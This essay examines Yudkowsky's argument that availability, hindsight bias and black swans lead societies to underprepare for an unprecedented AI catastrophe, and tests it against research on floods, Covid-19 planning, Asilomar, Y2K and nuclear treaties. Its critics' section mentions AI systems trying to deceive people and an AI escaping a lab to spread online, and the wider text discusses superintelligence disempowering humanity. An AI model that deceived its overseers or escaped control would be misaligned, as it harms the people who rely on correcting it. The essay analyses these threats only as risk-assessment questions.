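# Hindsight bias, black swans and preparing for an AI catastrophe without precedent

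## The argument and where it came from

*Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), edited by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković, is a collection of essays on disasters that could harm people worldwide, from asteroid impacts and pandemics to nuclear war and artificial intelligence (AI). In its fifth chapter, *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, Eliezer Yudkowsky surveyed what experimental psychologists know about predictable errors of reasoning and asked how those errors might distort estimates of a disaster that has never happened. He thought the matter urgent because hardly anyone wants to destroy the world, so if people do destroy it, they will probably do it by mistake.

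Yudkowsky worked at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small research group in Palo Alto, California, that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He wrote the chapter two years before the book came out. He released it with a separate chapter on AI in *Two draft papers*, an email sent to several mailing lists on June 4 (Yudkowsky, 2006), and advised anyone who meant to read both to start with the one on psychology. The three passages that matter here, on the availability heuristic, hindsight bias and black swans, are almost word for word the same in his draft of August 31, 2006, as in the book. Together they take up less than four printed pages.

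The availability heuristic is the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Yudkowsky's first illustration comes from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. More English words have R as their third letter than as their first, but most people guess the opposite because it is much easier to recall words by their first letter. Yudkowsky then notes that people on flood plains tend to treat the worst flood they have recently lived through as the worst possible, and that they take fewer precautions against large floods once a dam or levee has stopped the regular small ones. He extends this to human extinction in a single hedged sentence, suggesting that people may tend to underestimate the risk because humanity has never experienced an extinction event. A footnote credits Ćirković with a possible near-exception, the eruption of the Toba supervolcano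 around 73,000 BCE, which may have left only a few thousand people alive but happened too long before writing for anyone to remember it.

Hindsight bias means rating an outcome as more predictable once you know it happened than you would have beforehand. Yudkowsky briefly describes experiments on the effect, then turns to the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 because a seal, an O-ring, had lost its flexibility in the cold. There had been signs of trouble with the seals, but nobody knew beforehand which warning would turn out to matter. To prevent the accident, NASA would have had to act on every warning that seemed as serious as that one. People who look back think NASA only had to attend to the O-rings, so they badly underestimate what prevention would have required.

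The writer and former trader Nassim Taleb uses the term "black swan" for an event outside past experience that has extreme effects and that people explain afterwards as if it had been predictable. Yudkowsky treats black swans as an especially hard case of fat tails, patterns of outcomes in which rare, extreme events account for much of the total. He imagines a financial instrument that earns $10 with 98% probability and loses $1,000 with 2% probability. It looks steadily profitable, but its owner loses an average of $10.20 each time (0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 1,000 = −10.2). His real example is Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that had borrowed $125 billion against $4.72 billion of its own money. In 1998 the fund was hit by a market movement that its model, built on past data, had given a negligible probability. It lost more than $500 million on one day that year.

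In the same passage, Yudkowsky discusses the lessons people drew from the attacks of September 11, 2001, after which the US aviation authority banned box-cutters from aircraft. He thinks people learned about box-cutters and hijacked planes, but failed to learn that unforeseen disasters happen and that one should prepare for the unforeseen in general. He quotes Taleb to explain why few people support such preparation. Anyone can compute the cost of a preventive measure, but when no disaster follows, it is hard to tell whether the measure worked or nothing was going to happen anyway.

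None of this is about AI. Yudkowsky first mentions AI a little later in the chapter, as a possible defence. In a section on a different bias, he recommends strategies that would make humanity harder to wipe out whatever the threat. His examples are colonizing space and AI, for which he refers readers to his other chapter. The claims that turn these general observations into an argument about AI come from other texts, most of which are later.

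### The argument in five links

1. People expect what they remember. A disaster without precedent strikes them as less likely than it is, and they prepare for repeats of the disasters they know.
2. After a disaster, hindsight makes it look foreseeable and the lesson people draw is narrow. They guard against that disaster and go on believing that they would see the next one coming.
3. Rare, extreme events do much of the damage, and a clean record is poor evidence about them. A long run without accidents is what one would expect if a system were safe, but also, much of the time, if it were heading for ruin.
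4. AI may give no clear warning. There may be signs of danger, but people will be able to dispute each of them, and none will settle the matter in time for everyone to act.
5. The first failure may be the last. Suppose developers build a superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly every mental task, before they have solved alignment, the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. The result could be an existential catastrophe, an event that kills all humans or permanently destroys humanity's prospects. Nobody could then go back and correct the mistake.

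Societies often take precautions only after a disaster has shown the need for them. If all five links in the argument hold, waiting for a disaster is no use against the worst AI risks, and people have to prepare based on argument and indirect evidence.

Memory and hindsight could mislead people about a bank or a pandemic as easily as about AI. A society misled in this way can still recover from a surprise, fix the weakness it exposed and carry on, as the airlines did after 2001. But the argument claims that the first AI failure may be the last, which would leave no chance to recover. This claim doesn't depend on psychology, because even engineers without biases would have no second attempt after such a failure. The biases are reasons to think that real people will prepare for the first attempt too late or too little.

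Hindsight bias enters the argument through earlier disasters, since an extinction would leave no one to look back on it. Yudkowsky wrote in the 2006 draft that people who mistakenly believe the past was predictable conclude that the future is predictable too. They remember the Challenger O-rings as a plain warning that someone ignored, so they expect the next danger to come with a plain warning. The claim about AI and warnings contradicts that expectation.

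### Publication history

The claim about the first failure is the oldest of the AI links. In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom sorted risks by how many people they affect and whether the victims can recover. A car theft is personal and endurable, for example, and a genocide is local and terminal. An existential risk is global and terminal, meaning that intelligent life that began on Earth dies out or permanently loses most of its potential. Bostrom argued that humanity learned to handle dangerous animals, epidemics and industrial accidents by trial and error, because these happened many times and left survivors who could learn from them. With existential risks, he wrote, "There is no opportunity to learn from errors," so people have to anticipate new kinds of threat and bear the cost of prevention in advance. He added that we might find it hard to take these risks seriously enough because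 we have never witnessed such a disaster. Yudkowsky made a similar point about availability four years later.

Bostrom listed "badly programmed superintelligence" fourth among the sudden ways humanity could end, which he ranked roughly by probability. He put it after deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war and the shutdown of a computer simulation in which we might all be living. His example is a machine asked to solve a mathematical problem. It turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, and in the process kills the person who asked.

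The claim about warnings took its best-known form in October 2017, when MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) announced a new essay by Yudkowsky, *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do the whole range of mental work that people do. Yudkowsky predicted that no sign of its approach would ever be so clear that everyone agreed the time to act had come. He also applied the psychology of hindsight to AI, arguing that we can now pick out the signs that powered flight and nuclear energy were close because we know which ones mattered, but people at the time did not know that they were signs. The essay is about whether anyone will see AGI coming. Yudkowsky later dealt more fully with the separate question of whether AI will do some visible, instructive harm before it does anything worse.

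*AGI ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022), posted on the forum LessWrong on June 5, gives 43 reasons to expect AGI to be lethal. The third introduces the "first critical try", the first time AI systems could disempower humanity if they tried, so that nobody could correct a serious failure. Yudkowsky allows in the same point that people can gather all sorts of information from weaker systems beforehand. He also asks much less of alignment than the word usually suggests. In MIRI's edition of the list, he writes that he would accept an AI able to carry out some great feat of engineering with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, and that he would call the problem solved if there were any survivors at all.

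On September 16, 2025, MIRI announced the release of Yudkowsky's book with Nate Soares, MIRI's president, in *“If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies” release day!* (2025). In the book, written for the general public, they define superintelligence as AI that is smarter than humanity collectively and better than every human at almost every mental task. Steven Adler's review of the book quotes the passage where they describe the central difficulty as a gap between "before" and "after". Engineers can test their ideas on AI while it is too weak to kill everyone, they argue, but once it is strong enough, the ideas have to work the first time.

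In the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares discuss whether AI will produce warning shots, events short of catastrophe that show people a larger danger is real. Their answer in *Will there be warning shots?* is "Maybe", but they give reasons not to count on it. They argue that any AI disaster people survive will almost certainly be caused by a fairly weak system, and that people may then blame the terrorist who misused it or conclude that the AI was not clever enough. This repeats the earlier complaint about box-cutters. *The Lemoine Effect*, another part of the supplement, adds that the most easily alarmed person always raises an alarm too early, over a system that poses no threat. Others rightly dismiss it, and then find it hard to take the same alarm seriously when the technology has improved.

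Yudkowsky returned to the last link on May 4, 2026, in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (ASI is short for artificial superintelligence). The essay mostly clarifies the phrase "only one try", which he believed critics had taken to mean that nobody can learn anything from earlier AI. He used two lost space probes and the fall of France in 1940 as cases where people had learned a good deal in advance, but not enough.

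Critics have mostly disputed the argument's claims about AI rather than its psychology. In the discussion under *Irretrievability*, one reader collected replies to the 2022 list from the AI researchers Paul Christiano and Sam Marks and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. All three put much more weight on what people can learn from nonfatal failures. Marks also doubts that the warnings will be too faint to use, since AI systems may try to deceive people before they are good at it. A participant in the same discussion thought that the three men's dispute with Yudkowsky had to be about how much of what people learn from weak AI will still hold for AI that could kill them. The writer Timothy B. Lee, whom Adler quotes, fully expects an AI to escape from a lab one day and spread across the internet, but doubts that it could do harm on the scale of extinction, so on his view the first failure need not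 be the last. A review in Lawfare counts that as an open question, along with how hard alignment is and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman AI. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a direct reply to the book, disputes the fifth link's assumption that alignment is hard enough for the one attempt to go wrong.

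## How remembered disasters limit the ones people expect

Yudkowsky's suggestion that people may underestimate the risk of extinction because it has never happened is based on studies of much more ordinary dangers. In one experiment, reported in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) drew pairs from a list of 41 causes of death and asked which of each pair killed more Americans, and how many times more. The participants were students in Eugene, Oregon, and members of the local League of Women Voters, a civic organization. Another 74 people estimated the yearly number of deaths from each cause.

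People could usually pick the deadlier of two causes if it killed at least twice as many people as the other, but some of their mistakes were large. Strokes killed 85% more people than all accidents combined, yet only 20% of the students thought strokes killed more. The students also rated tornadoes as deadlier than asthma, which killed about 20 times as many people. In their yearly estimates, people overestimated deaths from rare causes and underestimated deaths from common ones. Lichtenstein and colleagues then warned a new group that vivid or well-publicized deaths might mislead them, but this group did no better.

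Two of the researchers, Barbara Combs and Paul Slovic, followed this up in 1979 by counting the deaths reported in two newspapers on opposite coasts of the United States. Diseases killed about 16 times as many people as accidents, but the papers ran more than three times as many articles about accidents (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980, *Facts vs. Fears*). The more deaths from a cause the papers reported, the more deaths people estimated, even after the researchers controlled for the actual number of deaths (the partial correlations were 0.89 and 0.85). Yudkowsky cites these correlations to show that people's errors correlate with selective reporting. Slovic and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove the reporting causes the errors, since editors may print what their readers already care about.

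Textbooks have said for decades that the media overreport dramatic causes of death and that people overestimate them, but the second finding has failed to replicate. Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, reanalysed estimates from the original American study of the 1970s and two later studies, one German and one Swiss. The media gave dramatic causes too much attention in all three. They still do in the United States. FlowingData's *Mortality in the news vs what we usually die from* (2025) reports on an Our World in Data analysis of 2023 articles from the New York Times, the Washington Post and Fox News, in which homicides and drug overdoses got heavy coverage and heart disease and cancer got little. But people overestimated the dramatic causes only in the American study. With the three studies combined, the data were five to seven times more likely if drama made no difference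 to people's estimates than if it did. In all three, the number of cases people knew of in their own social circles predicted their estimates.

This is arguably better for Yudkowsky's argument than the result it replaces. If people mostly count cases among those they know, they have none to count for a disaster that has never happened to anyone. Still, every cause on the list had killed people at some time, so these studies are limited evidence about a danger without precedent. The closest case is smallpox, which had killed nobody in the United States since 1949. The two groups that made yearly estimates put it at 88 and 37 deaths a year. Evidently people don't dismiss a danger they have heard of just because it has been absent for a generation. And if people overestimate rare causes of death in general, it isn't obvious why they would underestimate the rarest ones.

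### Flood plains and levees

The idea that experience limits the disasters people expect comes from the geographer Robert Kates, who interviewed home and business owners on flood plains for a 1962 dissertation. His main site was LaFollette, Tennessee, which a creek had flooded in 1950. Kates found that people had trouble picturing a flood much larger than those they had recently experienced, and that they let their precautions lapse. Travis, in *Appreciation for a 1962 dissertation and its author Robert W. Kates*, quotes a passage about business owners who stocked up on sandbags straight after the flood. They gradually got rid of the sand but saved the bags, and by the time Kates's interviewers visited, they weren't sure where the bags were. Some people in the town thought that dredging the creek had removed the danger.

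The experts also had trouble estimating the upper limit. One engineering calculation put the creek's once-in-1,000-years flood at one and a half times the maximum probable flood given by another source. Kates complained that such figures were often guesses stated as fact.

Repeated floods did prepare some towns well for floods of the usual kind. Kates compared LaFollette with five other towns, and in two of them, Aurora in Indiana and Darlington in Wisconsin, most owners felt certain that more floods would come. Aurora's owners had pumps and a practised routine for moving their goods upstairs, and Darlington had its own warning system. These preparations are compatible with a limit on the size of flood people expected. More recent research suggests that people misjudge the size of a disaster as well as its probability. Residents of New York City's flood plains typically underestimate how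 much they would lose in a flood, according to *Divergence between individual perceptions and objective indicators of tail risks*.

Yudkowsky, citing a 1978 book by Ian Burton, Kates and Gilbert White, writes that levees make people less careful and also raise the average yearly damage from floods, because floods become rarer but each one does much more damage. If a levee stops nine floods out of ten, for example, average yearly damage rises only if each flood that gets through does more than ten times as much damage as the average flood did before. Part of that increase comes from the fact that the biggest floods are the ones that get through, and the rest has to come from what people build behind the levee.

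The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers credits White, whose dissertation dates from 1942, with showing that flood works can increase damage by drawing people onto land they think is safe. Kates noted that average flood damage in the United States had not fallen in the 25 years after Congress set up a national flood control programme in 1936, despite heavy spending. But he gave three possible reasons for the rise in estimated yearly damage: people were building more on land that floods, data collection had improved, and flooding had increased in the short run. Only the first has anything to do with levees, and some of that building would have gone ahead without them. In 1995 the geographer Graham Tobin observed that nobody had yet made a comprehensive study of the levee effect. The mechanism is believable and White's warning still stands, but the evidence supports the effect only as a possibility,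 while Yudkowsky states it as a rule.

Heidi Kreibich and colleagues (2022) tested the ceiling more broadly in *The challenge of unprecedented floods and droughts in risk management*. They compared 45 pairs of floods or droughts, each pair from the same area, to see whether the second did less harm than the first. They found that risk management generally reduced the damage. But when the second event was much more severe than the first, it almost always did more harm, because it exceeded what the levees and reservoirs were designed to withstand. The two exceptions were floods in Barcelona and on the Danube in Austria and Germany, where better management and heavy investment kept the damage down.

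This fits the idea that people prepare for repeats of the disasters they know. It doesn't prove that they failed to imagine anything worse, since a bigger flood does more damage even to people who saw it coming, and a town may decide it can't afford a higher levee. The two exceptions suggest that a society can prepare for something worse than it has seen, although in both places an earlier flood had prompted the effort.

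### Why a short record misleads

People can misjudge rare events without any bias, because they haven't lived long enough to see how often those events happen. Suppose a town has a 1% chance of a serious flood each year, whatever happened the year before. Someone who lives there for 30 years has about a 74% chance (0.99^30) of never seeing one, a 22% chance of seeing exactly one, and a 4% chance of seeing more. A resident who judges only by those 30 years will most likely conclude that serious floods don't happen, while one who has seen a single flood will put the annual risk at one in 30, more than three times too high.

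These errors cancel out across many separate towns, so the average estimate is right. But neighbours live through the same floods, so they can't correct one another's estimates. Most towns will be too relaxed about floods, and a minority will be too worried.

It is a mistake to treat the worst flood in memory as the worst possible. If the river and the climate stay the same, the largest flood in any 60 years is as likely to fall in the second half as in the first. Someone who has watched the river for 30 years therefore has an even chance of seeing, in the next 30, a larger flood than any they have seen so far.

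Experiments show much the same thing on a small scale. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) asked 100 students at the Technion in Haifa to choose between pairs of gambles. Half the students read the odds. The others saw two buttons, each producing a random outcome from one of the gambles, and could press them as often as they liked before choosing one to play for real money. The choice most like buying insurance was between losing 3 points for certain and a 10% chance of losing 32, which was slightly worse on average (an expected loss of 3.2 points). Of the students who read the odds, 36% took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who learned by pressing the buttons.

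The students who pressed buttons typically stopped after about 15 presses, and across the six problems 78% of them saw the rare outcome less often than its true probability would predict. In the insurance-like problem, all 12 students who had seen the large loss less often than expected took the gamble, compared with only six of the 13 who had seen it at least as often as expected. Recent outcomes also influenced choices more than earlier ones, since the second half of a student's presses predicted 75% of final choices and the first half only 59%. Relying on recent outcomes gives rare events less weight, because they have seldom happened recently.

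Researchers dispute how much of this is psychology. Craig Fox and Liat Hadar argued in 2006 that sampling error explains it, since people can hardly give weight to an outcome they have barely seen. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, argue that people underweight rare events by more than sampling error can explain. The dispute matters because if people only lack information, telling them the odds should be enough to help. But in later experiments, people who knew the odds chose repeatedly between a certain loss of 1 and a one-in-20 chance of losing 20. At first they tended to accept the certain loss, but in fewer than five rounds, after seeing how the choices turned out, they came to prefer the gamble.

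These results also help explain the puzzle about rare causes of death. People tend to give a rare event too much weight when someone describes it to them and too little when they judge by their own experience. In an example from Hertwig and colleagues, parents who have read about a vaccine's rare side effects may be more alarmed than doctors who have vaccinated many children and hardly ever seen one. Slovic and colleagues describe how leading researchers on recombinant DNA, a technique for combining genetic material from different organisms, told the public about the remote risk that newly created organisms might escape. The researchers soon regretted this because more frightening scenarios got more publicity.

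The first step in the argument therefore needs a qualification, because people don't always underestimate the likelihood of a disaster without precedent. They can learn about it only from descriptions, and a vivid description may frighten them more than the evidence warrants. But that fear may fade over a long run of uneventful years. If the experiments are a guide, people who use AI every day without mishap will come to give its rare dangers less weight, even if they have read the warnings. However, the experiments involved small sums and probabilities of 2.5% or more, so they are weak evidence of how people will judge the risk of extinction.

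Insurance records show the fading on a larger scale. Slovic and colleagues note that purchases of earthquake insurance rise sharply after a quake and then fall steadily as memories fade. In *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, the economist Justin Gallagher (2014) measured this for floods across the United States. The number of flood insurance policies in a community rose by about 9% in the year after a flood, then fell back to its old level within about nine years. One flood adds little information about the long-run risk on a river that engineers have already mapped, so neither the rise nor the fall is easy to justify. The increase was about a third as large in communities that had not flooded but shared a television market with one that had. So the news can affect what people do, even if, as Pachur found, it has little effect on their estimates of how many people die from different causes.

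### When people see the risk and still do nothing

A mayor may know that a levee is too low and still have no incentive to raise it. It is hard to show that prevention worked, and Taleb points out that people who assess performance may also favour visible acts of heroism, and that history books leave out the heroic measures that prevented disasters. On this view, an official gains more from handling a disaster well than from preventing one.

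In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, the political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra (2009) compared presidential election results across US counties with federal spending on disasters. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief after a disaster but not for preparedness spending, even though Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 in later damage. This result fits Taleb's account, although there is a simpler explanation for part of it. People who receive relief know about it, while many voters may never hear about preparedness spending.

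Relief can also weaken an owner's incentive to prepare. *Risk transference and related trends* cites the concern that emergency aid may make people less self-reliant. Kates similarly found that flood-plain owners who expected to bear future losses themselves tried to do something about them, and that they accepted a loss more easily if the community helped with relief. An owner who expects relief can judge the risk accurately and still sensibly do nothing.

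People can overlook a risk they already know about, which is different from failing to imagine it at all. Slovic and colleagues describe an experiment in which students saw a diagram of why a car might not start and estimated what share of failures each cause would account for. Some saw a version without the branches for the starter, the ignition and mischief. They should have moved those failures into the category for all other problems, raising its share from about 8% to about 47%, but they only doubled it. Professional mechanics with about 15 years' experience did almost as badly. Both groups knew that ignitions fail and would have said so if asked, but they didn't think of it when making their estimates.

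The French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy is more interested in people who have thought of a disaster but can't believe it will happen. In *Pour un catastrophisme éclairé* (2002), he argues that the main obstacle to preventing catastrophes is that we do not believe what we know. His example is the philosopher Henri Bergson, who in the years before 1914 thought war both probable and impossible. Dupuy's claim is hard to test, because someone who says a flood is likely and then does nothing may not believe it, or may be short of money or counting on disaster relief. The repeated gambles are perhaps the closest thing to a test, since the players knew the odds and soon acted as if they had forgotten them.

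The legal scholar Jonathan Wiener (2016) brings several of these causes together in *The Tragedy of the Uncommons*, an essay on why societies neglect rare catastrophes. The first cause is "unavailability": people have no example to call to mind. The second, "mass numbing", is that concern doesn't grow in proportion to the number of victims. This overlaps with Dupuy's disbelief but differs from it, because someone can fully believe that a billion people might die and still feel little more than they would about a thousand. The third is "underdeterrence". The threat of a lawsuit or prison sentence normally gives people a reason to be careful, but not if the disaster would also destroy the courts or leave nobody to sue.

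Wiener concludes that the best reason to act early against such risks is that people can't learn about them from experience, and that uncertainty alone is a weaker reason. He also warns that a precaution against one catastrophe can make another more likely, so people should analyze precautions carefully before adopting them. Better analysis and more vivid scenarios may help people who haven't thought of a risk or can't quite believe in it, but they will do much less for an official who already believes the forecast and expects to leave office before the disaster.

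## Whether governments act before a first disaster

One might expect governments to prepare for disasters better than individuals do, because they employ people to think about disasters that most voters have forgotten or never seen. The United Kingdom had a system for assessing such risks before Covid-19. Its risk assessment ranked a pandemic among the gravest dangers to the country, and in 2019 many people in Britain and abroad believed that few countries were better prepared for one.

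Heather Hallett, the retired judge who chairs the public inquiry into the Covid-19 pandemic, concluded in *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024) that the UK had prepared for the wrong pandemic. Officials had planned for two kinds of outbreak. In the 2019 assessment, the worst case for influenza was 820,000 deaths, with half the population falling ill, while the worst case for any other new infectious disease was 200 deaths. In a House of Lords (2023) debate, a member of the committee that had examined the risk assessment system recalled hearing that a coronavirus pandemic might kill up to 100 people, but about 211,000 had died by the time of the debate.

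Both 2019 figures reflect past outbreaks. Influenza had caused deadly pandemics in 1918, 1957 and 1968. The much lower figure came from SARS, a coronavirus disease that spread to many countries in 2002 and 2003 but caused only one confirmed infection and no deaths in the UK. The government's expert advisers had warned that they couldn't yet estimate how likely or how severe a new outbreak of this sort would be. The health department still used SARS as its only model, much the same mistake that LaFollette's residents made about floods. Planners therefore had no reason to prepare for a new disease that spread as widely as flu.

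But forgetting doesn't explain all of it. In February 2016, officials rehearsed an outbreak of MERS, another deadly coronavirus disease, which had struck South Korea the year before. Their scenario grew to 50 cases and 650 possible contacts, and they listed 12 things to do afterward. The health department never assigned the tasks to anyone, and it didn't complete a briefing on South Korea's response or a comparison of quarantine with voluntary self-isolation, which were both on the list. The head of the government's civil emergencies secretariat told Hallett that it didn't have the capacity to plan for many different pandemics. Planners also assumed that a pandemic would make huge numbers of people ill whatever the government did, so they prepared to cope with the sick and the dead and gave little thought to stopping the spread.

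Several witnesses and government departments described Covid-19 as a black swan. Hallett disagrees, because SARS and MERS had already shown that a coronavirus pandemic was possible. Hindsight bias may have influenced that judgement, but some of the evidence for it predates the pandemic. The World Health Organization (WHO) listed both diseases as urgent research priorities in 2017. The next year it added "Disease X", a placeholder for an unknown infection that might cause the next pandemic.

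### Countries that had met SARS or MERS

South Korea quarantined about 17,000 people during its MERS outbreak. Afterwards it built up spare hospital beds for isolating patients and a network of laboratories that could expand testing quickly, and in January 2020 it used them to find and isolate people with Covid-19. Taiwan, which had been through SARS, also expanded testing quickly, and it restricted travel early. *The determinants of COVID-19 morbidity and mortality across countries* compares countries statistically and finds that those with experience of SARS did better against Covid-19 overall, although they had more confirmed cases in the first seven weeks, possibly because China is one of them.

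This is good evidence that a smaller disaster helps a country prepare for a larger one of the same kind, but weaker evidence that nothing else does. Few countries had a serious outbreak of SARS or MERS, and several of those that did are close neighbours with much else in common. Canada had a serious SARS outbreak in Toronto, but the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada (2022) found that the country's preparations languished in the following years as attention shifted elsewhere. The foundation hoped Canada could learn from places including Australia and New Zealand, which had seen hardly any SARS. Those two countries had the advantage of being islands and closed their borders early.

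### What the UK's risk assessment leaves out

Another member of the Lords committee had joined it hoping to examine existential risks from new technologies such as AI. In the Lords debate, this member complained that the government rarely thought more than two years ahead and gave too little weight to unlikely disasters with severe effects.

Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) write in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that the national assessment has a rule excluding emerging risks that are more than two years away or have less than a one-in-100,000 chance of happening in a year. Such a rule would exclude most of the disasters Yudkowsky worries about, whatever anyone thought of the evidence for them. However, the publications they cite for it date from 2018 and 2021, and the government has since changed its method.

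The Royal Academy of Engineering's *National Security Risk Assessment Methodology Review* confirms that the public version of the older assessment covered only the next two years. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* says that for the 2023 edition, departments estimated the chance of accidents and natural disasters over five years and kept the two-year period for deliberate attacks. A minister agreed in the House of Lords debate that the main focus was on the next five years.

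A five-year horizon is better than a two-year one, but it doesn't remove the difficulty with unprecedented disasters. Departments still have to estimate the likelihood of each risk as a percentage, and they discount highly unlikely versions of it before they settle on a worst case. They can estimate the chance of a flood from river records, but there are no such records for superintelligence. In 2021 the Royal Academy of Engineering advised the government to rank risks mainly by impact because likelihood is often so hard to judge, and Hallett agrees.

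The 2023 edition described AI, along with climate change and antibiotic resistance, as a chronic risk, a continuing problem that the government handles more through ordinary policy than through emergency plans. That edition removed chronic risks from the main assessment and promised a separate process for them. By the time the UK Government published *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), officials were monitoring how AI affected the other risks on the list, for instance by making cyberattacks faster and easier to launch. They had also added a risk called "digital resilience failure", again only after a failure had occurred, drawing on the worldwide computer outage of July 2024.

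### Precautions without a disaster

Governments have sometimes acted before a first disaster. Twelve countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, signed the Antarctic Treaty in 1959, which banned military bases and nuclear explosions on the continent. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans placing nuclear weapons in orbit. Nobody had fought a war in Antarctica or bombed a city from space, but there had been smaller incidents. In 1952 Argentine forces fired over the heads of a British party at Hope Bay, on the Antarctic Peninsula. In 1962 an American nuclear test about 400 kilometres above the Pacific damaged satellites and knocked out streetlights in Hawaii. The signatories also gave up little. Antarctica had slight military value, and ground-based missiles could already do most of what a bomb in orbit might have done.

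In 1974 Paul Berg and ten other scientists asked molecular biologists around the world to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, partly because they feared that bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and infect people. About 140 people met at Asilomar, in California, in February 1975 and agreed that most of the work could resume under safety rules that grew stricter with the estimated danger. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines based on their advice in 1976, and relaxed them within a few years as experience with the technique accumulated. The precautions delayed some researchers by months, and many had to work in more expensive laboratories. No engineered organism had hurt anyone, but researchers had long caught diseases from the ordinary microbes they studied, and in 1973 smallpox had escaped from a London laboratory and killed two people.

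The physicists who built the atomic bomb faced a danger with no precedent, even on a small scale. In 1942 Edward Teller raised the possibility that the heat of a nuclear explosion might make the nitrogen in the air undergo fusion, in a reaction that would spread through the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe calculated that the reaction would almost certainly lose energy too fast to sustain itself. In 1946, a year after the first test, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller reached the same conclusion in a fuller written argument, but thought that further work was highly desirable because they had so little experimental data.

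This precaution took only some of the time of a few physicists. The answer was reassuring, so nobody had to decide whether to give up the bomb to protect the atmosphere. The episode shows that experts will check for an unprecedented catastrophe, but not what they would have done with a worrying result in the middle of a war. Careful calculations can also be wrong. In a 1954 test at Bikini Atoll, American designers expected an explosion of about 6 megatons and got 15, because they had misjudged how one form of lithium in the bomb would behave.

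Congress paid for some protection against asteroids though no living person had seen one cause a disaster, but it paid a lot more after a scare. The surveys it funded came after a good deal of evidence. Scientists knew about ancient craters and about the 1908 explosion over Tunguska, in Siberia, that flattened some 2,000 square kilometres of forest. In 1980 researchers proposed that an impact had killed off the dinosaurs, and in 1994 astronomers watched pieces of a comet hit Jupiter and leave dark marks as large as the Earth. NASA set out in 1998 to find at least 90% of the nearby asteroids a kilometre or more across within ten years, and reached that goal about two years late. For much of that time it spent around $4 million a year. In 2013 a much smaller object exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk and injured about 1,500 people. NASA's budget for finding asteroids rose from about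 $20 million in 2012 to $40 million in 2014.

Repairing the Y2K bug cost far more than any of these, with worldwide estimates of several hundred billion dollars. Many computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year and would have confused 2000 with 1900. Very little broke on January 1, 2000, and people still argue about whether the repairs worked or the danger was always small. Sceptics point out that countries such as Italy started late and had few serious failures, although late starters could use software that others had already fixed. This is Taleb's difficulty with prevention on a large scale. But Y2K wasn't a danger without precedent either. Shop terminals had already rejected credit cards that expired in 2000, and everyone knew the deadline. Engineers could also set a test computer's clock forward and watch the program fail, which nobody can do with a superintelligence.

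These examples refute the claim that societies prepare only for what has already happened. They are less reassuring about a danger that has no precedent and would be expensive to avoid. Companies and governments spent heavily on Y2K after seeing small failures, while the physicists addressed a wholly new danger at almost no cost. Asilomar perhaps comes closest to falling between the two. If Taleb is right that successful prevention is forgotten, though, the list may understate how often governments act early.

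### What a first disaster changes

Governments that wait for a disaster may not act even after one. The political scientist John Kingdon proposed that major policy changes happen when people recognize a problem, somebody has a workable solution ready, and the politics are favourable, all at the same time. He called this opportunity a policy window and thought it usually closes quickly. A disaster can make people recognize a problem, but it may not bring a solution or a government willing to act.

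Nuclear accidents make a useful comparison. On March 28, 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. It released very little radiation, but around 140,000 people left the area. American regulators changed their rules on training and emergency planning, and the industry founded an institute to inspect its own plants. Other countries sent observers and improved their own procedures. They did not sign a treaty, because the accident had hurt nobody abroad and the United States could correct the faults it had found without their help.

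A reactor at Chernobyl exploded on April 26, 1986, and its fallout spread across much of Europe. The Soviet government admitted the accident only after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation on April 28. By the end of September, countries had adopted two binding conventions, one requiring them to warn others of a nuclear accident and one on helping each other in an emergency.

Governments could move this fast because much of the work was already done. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear body, had both Soviet and Western members, and it had published voluntary guidelines on both subjects since Three Mile Island. The conventions were also narrow. They set out what governments should do after a reactor fails, and governments did not adopt a binding convention on the safety of the plants themselves until 1994.

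The severity of an accident doesn't determine how governments respond to it. The 2011 Fukushima accident has the same rating as Chernobyl, the highest on the international scale, but it led the IAEA's members to adopt only a non-binding action plan. They already had treaties on warnings and assistance by then, and most of the fallout drifted over the Pacific, which may explain some of the difference from the response to Chernobyl.

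The ozone layer is a more encouraging example. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that CFCs, gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. The United States banned CFCs from most spray cans in 1978 because of this prediction. In March 1985 countries signed a general convention on protecting the ozone layer, but it contained no binding cuts. Two months later British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and in 1987 the Montreal Protocol added binding cuts. Countries have since phased out about 98% of the substances it covers, relative to 1990 levels.

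The ozone hole was an alarming measurement. Governments took some of the important steps before it was discovered, and the rest before it had noticeably harmed most people. It helped that DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, came to support limits when it expected to profit from substitutes. Ronald Reagan's administration, which generally disliked regulation, also backed a strong treaty.

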